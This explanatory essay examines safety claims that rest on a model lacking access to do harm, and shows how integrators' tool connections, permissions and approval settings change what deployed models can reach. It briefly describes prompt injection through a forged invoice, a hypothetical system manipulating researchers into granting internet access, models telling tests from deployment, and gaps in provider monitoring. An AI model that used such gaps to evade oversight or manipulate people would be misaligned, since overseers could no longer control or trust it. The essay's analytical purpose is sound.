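# When other companies decide what an AI model can reach: integrators, model providers and safety assurances that rest on lack of opportunity

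## What does it mean to call a model safe because it lacks the opportunity to do harm?

An opportunity-based assurance is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) model will not cause a particular harm because its deployments do not give it the access it would need. It differs from an inability claim, which is that the model could not cause the harm even with that access. A model's developer can use either claim to explain to a regulator, a customer or the public why it considers the model safe to release. The difference matters most for general-purpose models that other companies build into their products, because those companies decide what the model can reach.

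A model may fail to commit payment fraud because it lacks the ability or because it lacks the opportunity. One model cannot plan the fraud because its fake invoices name the wrong supplier and ask for such absurd amounts that any clerk would reject them. The fraud would still fail if that model were connected to the company's payment system, though the model may send money to the wrong place by mistake, which is a different harm. A second model can plan the whole scheme, but it works inside a program that only summarises documents and has no connection to a payment system. Neither model commits the fraud, so someone who watched only the outcomes could not tell them apart until somebody connected the second model to the payment system.

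Philosophers who write about ability draw a related distinction. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) separates generic capabilities from specific ones. "Jian can hit a homerun" is a generic claim, and "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch" is a specific one. The generic claim may be true even while Jian is at home without a bat. Someone who says a model is unable to do harm denies that it has the generic capability, whereas someone who gives an opportunity-based assurance grants the capability, or at least leaves it open, and denies that the model will have the opportunity to use it.

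### Models, systems and the companies between them

A model is the trained component that takes in text, images or sound and produces an output, and a system is the working product around it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

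Many outside companies use such models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its output. The model stays on the provider's servers. The customer's software determines what happens to the output, and it can offer the model tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as sending an email or moving a motor, that software runs when the model requests it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, taking a series of actions towards a goal. Developers call the code that connects these parts "scaffolding".

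Four parties are usually involved. The model provider develops a general-purpose model and offers it to others. The integrator builds that model into a product or system. The EU's AI Act calls this company a "downstream provider" when it supplies the result. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority, and the end user is the person who operates it. In the payment case, a model provider might sell API access to a software firm that makes a bookkeeping assistant. A wholesaler buys the assistant, and a clerk in its accounts office types the requests. The software firm decides whether the assistant has a payment tool, and the wholesaler decides which bank account the tool can draw on, both without the model provider's involvement.

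Real chains are often more complicated. One company can hold several roles, as OpenAI does when it develops GPT-5 and also runs ChatGPT. A chain can also have extra links, such as technology consultancies that resell or relicense access to someone else's model (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023, *The value chain of general-purpose AI*). The same paper reports that tens of thousands of developers were using OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, and that it was built into more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) find that the companies and individuals who modify other parties' models are spread across the globe and growing in number. They think it unlikely that the original developer could predict the risks of every modification. They include people who add scaffolding in this group, but not people who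 use a model unmodified.

### Affordances

AI safety researchers call the things that the software firm and the wholesaler control in this example affordances. An affordance is something a particular deployment lets a model do, through its tools, permissions, data, hardware and level of oversight. In November 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, defined available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system". Apollo Research wrote in a companion piece, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, that affordances define which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation. Model providers use the word too. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes sabotage as when a model with "powerful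 affordances" within an organisation uses them against that organisation's systems or decision-making.

Sharkey and colleagues split capability into three sets. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Without an internet connection, browsing the web can be one of a system's absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual capabilities. Reachable capabilities are the contextual capabilities plus whatever the system could do with further affordances it could obtain from its current context. In their example, a system that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web could find a calculator there. Giving a system a new tool enlarges its contextual and reachable capabilities but does not change its absolute capabilities.

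In these terms, an inability claim is about a model's absolute capabilities, while an opportunity-based assurance is about its contextual capabilities. A careful assurance of this kind also has to cover reachable capabilities. For example, a bookkeeping assistant with no payment tool can still get at the company's money through a web browser that is already logged in to its bank.

### The argument in steps

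Written out, the opportunity-based assurance has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Harm H requires access A.
2. No deployment gives the model access A.
3. So the model will not cause H.

The logic is sound, so everything depends on whether the premises are true.

The first premise is easy to get wrong because it depends on how the harm is worded. The model needs a connection to a payment system if H is "the model itself transfers the money". But if H is "a fraudulent transfer takes place", a model that can only write text may be enough, since the clerk who reads the text has access to the payment system. The access that matters therefore includes access to people who can act. Sharkey and colleagues count a monitor, together with the people looking at it, among a system's interfaces. They also describe a hypothetical system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal, through which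 it manipulates researchers into granting it internet access.

The second premise must hold for every deployment, including those built by other companies. A provider can check it directly for its own chat product, because it wrote the code, knows which tools the model can call, and can remove any of them. But that product is only one of thousands of deployments, and the provider did not build its customers' products. The requests that reach its servers show only part of the systems they come from.

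Even if almost no customer would give a model access A, the claim that none does quickly becomes less likely to be true as the number of products grows. Suppose each product has a small chance *p* of giving the model that access, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* products does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 55% for the 600 apps of GPT-3's early days and below 1% for 5,000 products. Independence is a crude assumption, since integrators copy one another's designs, which would probably make the access cluster in fewer, larger groups, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

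The premise that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm also has to stay true, because the conclusion is about what the model will do. An inspection covers only the deployments that exist at the time. A new customer, or an existing customer's software update, can add the missing access without any change to the model. A provider can limit the premise to the products it runs itself, but the conclusion then covers only the harm the model might cause inside those products.

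### Where the argument sits among safety cases

Engineers call a structured argument of this sort a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes the standard definition from the safety-engineering literature, where a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Its use in AI is recent. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

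The most influential classification of such arguments for AI is in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but its categories also fit smaller harms. It illustrates them with reasons to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the robber is an infant, and a control argument is that the robber is in jail. A trustworthiness argument is that the robber could steal the diamond but does not, and a deference argument is that the head of the security service vouches that the diamond is secure.

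An inability argument must show that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, including on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. An opportunity-based assurance cannot meet that standard and is not meant to. It is closest to a control argument, since both leave open the possibility that the model might do harm if it were free to.

The second premise differs from a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues use the term, in two ways that weaken it. First, a control argument rests on measures that the developer puts in place, whereas the second premise rests largely on choices that customers make. Second, a control argument comes with a test. The developer assumes that some users and some AI systems will look for the best way round the restrictions, and a red team (a group that plays the attacker) tries to find it first. A missing connection gives a red team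 nothing to attack. If no customer has yet linked the model to a payment system, there may still be no barrier to stop the next customer from doing so. Clymer and colleagues do include a step where the developer justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting, such as the assumption that companies with fine-tuning access (the ability to train the model further) will follow the terms of service. A claim about what customers have connected would fit there, but it would need its own evidence.

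Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness as models improved. For some harms, the inability stage is already ending. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. When a provider can no longer claim that its model is unable to do something, a claim about what the model can access becomes much more attractive.

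A safety case also has to state its scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, point out that for the most capable general-purpose systems the scope will often be a widespread deployment in which many people use the system in open-ended ways. An inability argument can cover such a deployment because it does not depend on the setting, but an opportunity-based assurance is much harder to support because its second premise has to rule out open-ended use.

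McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, contrast "downstream" safety work, which assesses a system in its context of use (for a self-driving car, the road layout, the speed limits and the weather), with the "upstream" work typical of frontier AI, which looks at a model apart from any specific application. An assurance that rests on lack of opportunity is a downstream claim, because it depends on the context of use, but it is made from an upstream position. Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, while older industries keep a case current from early development until the system goes out of service. That objection seems to me hard to answer for a claim about access, which can stop being true on any working day.

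### What a test of the model leaves open

Providers support their claims about capability with tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how this might work for cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the harm could come about, derives safer "proxy tasks" from them, defines the settings in which the model attempts those tasks, and connects the results to the main claim. Those settings include the model's tools. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, suggest a proxy task of setting up an account on an online labour marketplace with a browser, which the tester has to supply. The result then applies to the model with that browser and whatever else the tester provided, but an integrator may provide something better.

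Integrators can change a system's capabilities as well as its access. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no offensive cyber skills of its own, whose operator puts the documentation for attack software into its standing instructions. The resulting system may have skills that the model alone lacked. Giving the model a searchable database of the same material could have a similar effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, observes that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and argues that the single model is therefore a poor target for regulation.

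Tests have limits even before an integrator is involved. Sharkey and colleagues note that observing a system's behaviour can establish that it has a capability, but cannot conclusively establish that it lacks one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which models often do better in tests than in real use. But they also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

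Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be settled by looking at the model alone, because safety depends to a large extent on the context of deployment. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to this as a blanket statement, because some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and a model's inability to do harm is probably the best candidate for an exception. Clymer and colleagues ask for a "margin of safety", meaning that the model falls well short of the dangerous task even after being trained for it, because no red team will find the best scaffolding. GPT-2, a small model from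 2019, has such a margin for catastrophic harm. A model that fails that badly when tested on planning a fraud will very likely fail inside a bookkeeping assistant too. If it succeeds or only just fails, the wholesaler can't learn from the test what its own assistant might do with the company's bank account.

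## How do customers connect a model to tools, company systems and machines?

When the model in the bookkeeping assistant requests a tool, the software around the model runs it. Developers call this tool calling or function calling, and it works much the same way at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the clerk at the wholesaler asks the assistant whether the company has paid the cardboard supplier's March invoice. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides what happens next into five steps:

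1. The software firm's program sends the provider's API the clerk's question and a list of tools. Each entry has a name, such as "find_invoice", a plain-language description of when to use the tool, and a schema that sets out its inputs (here a supplier and a month).
2. The model returns a structured request to use "find_invoice", with the supplier's name and "March" filled in.
3. The firm's program reads that request and runs its own code. The code logs in to the wholesaler's accounting system with a key that the wholesaler issued, and looks up the invoice.
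4. The program sends the result back to the model together with the earlier messages.
5. The model writes an answer for the clerk or requests another tool, and in that case the program goes back to step 3.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Claude receives the customer's description of a tool and the result that the customer's code returned, but not the code itself.

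A provider can't always tell from the requests it receives what a customer's tool does. One of OpenAI's code samples contains a function called "send_email" that prints the message on the developer's screen instead of sending it, then returns the status "sent". The code includes an instruction to replace the function with a real service. A software firm could test its assistant with this dummy for weeks, then swap in a working mail function with the same name and description. The model could then send email, but the requests reaching the provider would look the same as before.

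Some important details may never pass through the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in information that their program already has. In its example, the model requests "submit_refund" with no inputs, and the developer's code adds the order number. The same design would work for payments, with the software firm's code supplying the payee and the amount.

When the customer runs the tool, what the model can reach depends on code and permissions that the model provider doesn't hold. The provider can train its model to decline some requests and can close a customer's account, but it can't withdraw the key to the wholesaler's accounting system, because the wholesaler issued that key to somebody else.

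### Tools that the provider runs

Providers host some tools themselves. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and customers only have to switch them on. Anthropic can change or remove these tools for everyone at once, but it reports that the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that customers define.

Anthropic writes the tool descriptions for a few common operations, such as running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), editing files and controlling a desktop or browser. The customer's software carries out these operations on a computer the customer chooses. Anthropic has also trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact descriptions, which makes the model more reliable with them than with a customer's own version.

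A customer can offer a model its own tools alongside the ones the provider hosts, so using a hosted tool doesn't keep a deployment within the provider's control either. For example, a model might find a supplier's new address with Anthropic's web search and then request a call to the customer's tool for changing supplier records.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, a developer has to write a separate connection for every service. To avoid this, Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard it released in November 2024. A service's owner, or anyone else, can write a small program called an MCP server, which lists tools and runs them on request. Any application that supports the protocol can then use those tools.

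Some MCP servers run on the customer's own machine. Others run on the internet, and the model provider may call those itself. In OpenAI's guide to remote MCP servers, the developer's request contains the server's web address and, where the server requires one, an access token (a string of characters that works like a temporary key). OpenAI's API fetches the list of tools from the server. When the model calls a tool, the API sends the call to the server and adds the result to the conversation. The call goes through OpenAI's computers, but a third party wrote the tool and the customer's token determines what it can access. By default, the developer must approve each call before the API sends any data to the server, but a developer who trusts the server can set the approval option to "never".

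Because a product receives the list of tools while it is running, a third party can add to the list after the product has shipped. Suppose the wholesaler's bank has an MCP server that only reports account balances, and later adds a tool for making payments. A bookkeeping assistant that loads the bank's whole list would offer its model the payment tool in the next new conversation, without any change by the software firm. The firm could have prevented this by naming the tools it wanted, which OpenAI's API allows, and the bank might still refuse the payment if the token didn't cover it, but someone has to set those limits beforehand. An existing tool can also change while keeping its name, and Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* warns users that server developers "may update tool behavior unexpectedly".

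That help page is about Claude's own apps, where the person adding the tools may be the end user. Someone on a free plan can connect Claude to one outside service, including one that Anthropic has not verified. Outside developers have sometimes released tools well before the providers did. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar that appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August. During those months, a provider's model could have had access to someone's calendar even though the provider's own apps had no calendar tool.

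### Whose permissions does an agent use?

A company's accounting system grants permissions to accounts rather than to models, so an agent has to use an account and can do whatever that account can do.

An agent may use an employee's account. The employee usually signs in through OAuth, a standard procedure in which the service issues a token and the agent never sees the password. The agent can then read and change what the employee can, within the token's scopes, which are the kinds of action it covers. Or the agent may use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Anthropic points out that when a company connects Claude through a shared key, everyone who uses the connection gets that key's access. It recommends a key that covers only what all of those people should be able to reach.

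Either kind of account can give a model more access than its task requires. For example, a clerk who used to work in personnel may still be able to open the payroll folder because nobody removed the permission. The clerk has no reason to look there, but an assistant using the clerk's account will search that folder too if it checks every folder for the word "invoice".

Scopes can also be broader than the tools that use them. OpenAI's older built-in connection to Gmail has tools for searching and reading email but none for sending it. Yet OpenAI lists these tools as needing the "gmail.modify" scope, which, as the name suggests, also covers changes to the mailbox. If an integrator later wrote a tool for changing the mailbox, the token might already allow it.

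### From output to motors

A tool can also operate a machine. In a common design, the integrator gives the model a tool such as "move_arm", which the model calls with a target position written as a few numbers. A controller on the robot works out the angle of each joint and the current for each motor, and corrects them many times a second using sensor readings. The model then receives a result, such as the arm's new position or a camera image. A large language model that answers over the internet is too slow to steer motors from moment to moment, so it sets the targets and the controller handles the movement.

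Stein lists robotic arms among the things that agent tools can operate, and found public tools for navigating drones. When a model operates a robotic arm, the provider's servers handle only the name of a tool and some coordinates, which look the same whether the arm holds a pipette or a saw. Limits on speed, force or position belong in the arm's controller, but the integrator may not have set them.

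### An invoice assistant in four stages

The wholesaler's assistant could go from reading invoices to paying them without a new model. The table shows a hypothetical version of it at four stages.

| Stage | What changes | Who changes it | What the model can now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reading | The assistant gets tools that find and read invoices | The software firm writes the tools, and the wholesaler issues a read-only login | Tell the clerk what an invoice says |
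| 2. Email | It gets a tool that sends email from the accounts office's address | The wholesaler's IT department connects the mailbox | Send company information to outsiders, and ask people for things in the company's name |
| 3. Payments | It gets a tool that prepares bank transfers, which the clerk approves one by one | The wholesaler gives the assistant's service account payment rights | Put a transfer to any account in front of the clerk |
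| 4. No approval | The clerk no longer approves transfers | The finance manager changes a setting | Send money before anyone has looked |

Suppose a fraudster sends the wholesaler an invoice for €4,800 that seems to come from the cardboard supplier but gives a different bank account. The model doesn't notice the difference at any stage.

At the first stage, the assistant reports that €4,800 is due and gives the fraudster's account number. The clerk may notice that the number is new, or may pay.

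With email, the assistant can write to the real supplier to confirm the new account, which makes it more useful and possibly safer. But the invoice might contain hidden instructions to forward the company's supplier contracts. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Stein notes that an agent can act on such instructions only if it has tools, and email is this assistant's first tool. The assistant can also reach the money indirectly, by emailing the finance manager to ask for an urgent transfer.

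At the third stage, the assistant fills in the transfer, and the clerk sees it in a list with sixty others. The clerk's approval is only as useful as the clerk's checking is careful. After the clerk has rejected nothing for some months, the finance manager decides that the approval step wastes time and switches it off. The company then loses €4,800 to the next forged invoice before anyone reads it.

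The model keeps the same weights (the numbers that training produces), version name and test results throughout. Only its contextual capabilities, in Sharkey and colleagues' sense, have grown. A provider's claim that its model could not move the wholesaler's money would be true of the product at the first stage, leaving aside what the clerk might do with its answers, but false by the fourth.

The last change is also the hardest to notice from outside, because it adds no tool. If the clerk's approval was part of the software firm's program, the model received the same tool description and returned the same payment request before and after the change. The only difference in the traffic might be that the result now came back in a second, without the wait for the clerk.

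Commercial products have similar settings. HubSpot, a business software company, sells a platform called Breeze on which customers make their own agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but that agents triggered automatically, for instance by a change to a record, can work in the background without approval.

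### How common is this?

No public source counts all the products that connect models to tools. Two studies from early 2026 provide partial data, one by examining well-known agents in detail and the other by counting the tools that developers publish.

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and selected 30 agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, use tools to change things outside itself, and handle general tasks without programming by the customer. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations, but ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

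Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only those companies and some Chinese developers run their own models, so the other agent makers depend on outside providers. Nine of the agents let the customer choose between providers, and 20 support MCP, which lets customers add tools that neither the model provider nor the agent's maker wrote.

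The makers disclose much less about safety. The index has 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, eight for each agent, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The 13 enterprise agents had the largest share of gaps, with no information for 66% of their fields. Only four products, all from companies with their own models, had a safety document about the agent itself and not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Platforms on which customers build agents generally offered safeguards as optional modules.

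A company with an empty field may have run tests and kept the results private, but a buyer or regulator can't rely on unpublished tests. The selection also favours large companies and popular products, so the index provides little information about the small software firm in the wholesaler's chain.

To count the tools, Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, gathered 73,338 possible MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of such servers. Removing duplicates and using a language model to remove entries that weren't real servers left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The same language model sorted the tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the sorting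 81% of the time. To estimate use, Stein took download figures from two software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Servers that could make payments increased from 47 to 1,578 over the same period.

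The study counts downloads, which show that a tool was installed but not that a model ever called it. It also treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a popular server with many action tools can change the percentages a lot. Most action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, and 67% of all the tools were for software development and other IT tasks. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools typically helped with the less serious parts of the job. For example, medical tools processed images but didn't authorise prescriptions. The count also leaves out private tools that companies wrote for their own systems, which probably include the invoice assistant's tools. The shift from reading to acting seems well supported as a trend among developers who use public tools, but the 65% is not an estimate of how many deployed agents can act.

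Two other results bear on whether anyone could track what models can reach. Companies that publish tools for their own services, such as PayPal and Stripe, account for about 5% of the tools but more than half of the downloads. A single change to one of those servers could give many products the same new access at once. Much of the growth is in general-purpose tools. Stein observes that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has clear risks, whereas a browser can download a necessary file or malware. An inspector can tell roughly what a model can reach from a list of narrow tools, but if the list includes a browser, the inspector also has to know which websites the user has logged in to.

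New connections are also getting easier to make. The share of new MCP servers whose first month of code shows traces of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude, mostly through its coding tool, accounted for more than two thirds of the servers with such traces.

### Chains with several integrators

The wholesaler bought its assistant from a single software firm, but many products involve more companies. With HubSpot's Breeze, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer fills in templates to make its own agent. HubSpot decides which tools are available, while the customer chooses which to switch on and who approves their use. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product that neither side fully controls, because the platform can't anticipate every deployment and the customer can't inspect the model's underlying behavior.

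The invoice assistant could easily involve a longer chain of companies. A cloud company might host the model, and the software firm might build the assistant on another company's workflow platform that runs in that cloud. A consultancy might then install the assistant at the wholesaler and connect it to the bank's MCP server. There would be four companies between the model provider and the wholesaler, not counting the bank, and the provider might have a contract with only the cloud company.

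Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that each participant in such a chain can typically see and control only the part it manages. Their example is an imaginary workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they are feeling overwhelmed. A company database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a caring reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Because the language model only wrote the reply, testing it alone would reveal nothing about the private messages, the classification or the report.

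The chain may still be incomplete when the agent starts work. Neumann and Singh expect agents to choose more of their services as they work, and OpenAI already has a feature that lets a model search for tools and load them during a task. The software firm may then have to check its records to find out which services the assistant used on a particular day.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them. It questions whether disclosure duties will be enough when so many parties share responsibility. The invoice assistant shows why claims about access are especially vulnerable to these gaps. The model provider knows how the model performs in tests, the software firm knows which tools it wrote, and the bank knows which payments its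 server accepts. Only the wholesaler knows that the clerk has stopped approving transfers, and its finance manager, who changed one setting to save time, has no particular reason to tell the others.

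## What can the model provider still see and change?

A model provider can read what a customer's software sends to the model and what the model writes back. For the invoice assistant, that includes the software firm's standing instructions, the clerk's question, the tool descriptions, and the text of any invoice a tool has returned. If the model fills in a transfer of €4,800, the provider can also see the amount and the account number.

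The next steps happen on other companies' computers. The software firm's program may carry out the transfer, hold it for the clerk, or discard it if the firm is only running a test. The bank checks whether the service account has payment rights. Three weeks later, the real cardboard supplier may call to ask why it hasn't been paid. The provider learns of these events only if someone mentions them in a later message to the model, and that message could be wrong, like the "sent" returned by OpenAI's dummy email function.

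### What Anthropic found in its API traffic

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such requests to study what customers' agents do. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call with its context, such as the standing instructions and earlier conversation, and judged whether the agent had any safeguards, whether a person was involved, and whether the action was reversible. It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent was working). For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, but they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could.

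About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, though less often in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Actions that appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of the total. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.

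These figures are inferences from text and could be too high or too low. In Anthropic's checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But it also notes that someone may review an agent's work later, in a part of the customer's system Anthropic can't see, which would make the true figure higher.

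Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions took place. It can't determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were tests. In one group of calls to move metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory, some may have moved real containers and others may have gone to a simulator.

The 0.8% is a share of calls rather than of agents or jobs. If an agent makes 125 calls to process a batch of invoices, and the last call sends a payment, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible, but every batch includes a payment. Anthropic can't check how common this pattern is because it can't reliably link separate API requests into a single session.

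The study also leaves out any group of similar calls that came from too few customers. This protects privacy and barely distorts a description of typical use. However, it is especially likely to exclude a customer with an unusual connection, and that connection could be enough to make an assurance based on lack of opportunity false.

Anthropic can see much more in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can follow a session from start to finish. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic can therefore observe in its own product the kind of change that the wholesaler's finance manager made without telling anyone.

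Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, and it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Watching may suit programmers, who can test code before they release it, but a clerk who notices a wrong bank transfer after the assistant has sent it has much less chance to intervene.

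### Retention and identifiers

A provider can look for misuse as requests arrive or search its records later. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs can contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks.

OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention, which means it doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its automated systems still check each interaction, but its staff can't go back and read the content. OpenAI does keep images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it has a legal duty to report them. It can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for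 a particular model, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read content that its classifiers flag.

Not every part of the API supports zero data retention. OpenAI's service for running agents, for example, stores the agents' data until the customer deletes it. If the model uses a remote MCP server, the server's owner also receives data and applies its own retention policy. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps a separate log of changes to a customer's OpenAI account, such as new API keys, but that log wouldn't show what rights the assistant has at the wholesaler's bank.

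OpenAI relies on its customers' software to distinguish one end user from another. The software can, but doesn't have to, attach a "safety identifier" to each request. OpenAI advises customers to create the identifier by hashing a username or email address, which produces a code that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then see that several suspicious requests came from the same user without knowing who that user is. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that this lets OpenAI block one user instead of the whole organisation.

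The integrator also chooses the codes. If it creates a new one at every login, a blocked user can regain access by logging in again. Some agents have no end user to identify. When an incoming email starts the invoice assistant, the software firm could send a code for the wholesaler's service account, but that code would not identify a person.

When a model provider requires a user identity, OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, creates a new one by hashing the customer's user code with its own data. It never forwards the original code. If the customer sends no code, all its users share one identity, so a block that one user triggers can affect everyone on the account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar way of passing user codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

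The table compares six ways of getting access to a model.

| Access route | What the provider can read | Whether it can identify the end user | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app (Claude Code) | Whole sessions, including approvals and interruptions | Yes, by account | A feature, an account or the whole app |
| Its API (OpenAI, default settings) | Requests and responses, in logs that it normally keeps for up to 30 days | Only as a code, if the customer sends one | One coded user, the customer's whole organisation, or a tool that OpenAI hosts |
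| Its API with zero data retention (OpenAI) | Automated systems read each interaction, but staff can't read it later, with a few exceptions | Only as a code, if the customer sends one | The same as with default settings, and also zero data retention itself for a particular model |
| A third-party cloud platform | Depends on who runs the model and what the cloud company shares | Depends on what the cloud company shares | Future supply to the platform, but perhaps not a single customer without the cloud company's help |
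| A reseller (OpenRouter) | The requests that the reseller forwards | Only as a hashed code, which may cover all of a customer's users | One coded user, or everyone who shares the code |
| A copy on the customer's premises | Nothing, unless the software reports back | No, unless the software reports back | Updates and support, but not the running copy unless it has a remote lock |

The entries for cloud platforms and installed copies are inferences from who runs the computers, and a contract between the companies could change them. For example, a cloud company could agree to alert the model provider whenever it suspects abuse. Installed copies may be less common than API access, but in 2023 Küspert and colleagues listed selling model weights to customers as a possible business model.

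### Why customers limit what the provider can see

Customers often have good reasons to keep their data away from the model provider. The wholesaler's invoices show what it pays for cardboard, which would interest a competitor. Its payroll folder contains the salaries of employees who never agreed to let an AI company read them. Logs can also leak if they are stored. OpenAI reports that its customers handle health data, financial records, confidential business plans and proprietary research, and that requiring them to let the provider retain sensitive content would, for many organisations, conflict with their security obligations or with promises they have made.

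An integrator has its own trade secrets to protect. Its standing instructions and tool descriptions may be the most valuable part of its product, and the model provider that receives them may sell a competing product. Cursor, a code editor that offers OpenAI's models, competes with OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex. Since March 2023, OpenAI's policy has been not to train on API data unless the customer opts in, but customers can't easily verify this.

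Data protection can reduce monitoring as a side effect. A software firm that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must first adopt zero data retention or another setting that restricts what OpenAI keeps or who can read it. Banks and hospitals are especially likely to want such restrictions, and their agents may also handle large payments or medical records. The provider may therefore be least able to monitor some of the deployments where a mistaken assurance would be especially damaging.

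OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict with Private Safety Processing, which it announced in August 2026 and now describes in its documentation. The older checks under zero data retention examine each interaction separately, so they can miss someone who spreads an attack over several accounts, or an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content.

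This could catch misuse that a check of single messages would miss, without requiring the wholesaler to show anyone its invoices. But if OpenAI received a severe fraud alert about the wholesaler's account, it might need the wholesaler's help to find out whether a criminal or an auditor wrote the messages. The system also uses the same text as the older checks, so it can't show who approves the transfers.

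Customers could disclose what their agents can do without disclosing the data. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a way to score an agent's autonomy from its scaffolding code, without running the agent. The model provider doesn't have this code for the invoice assistant, but it could ask the software firm for the score.

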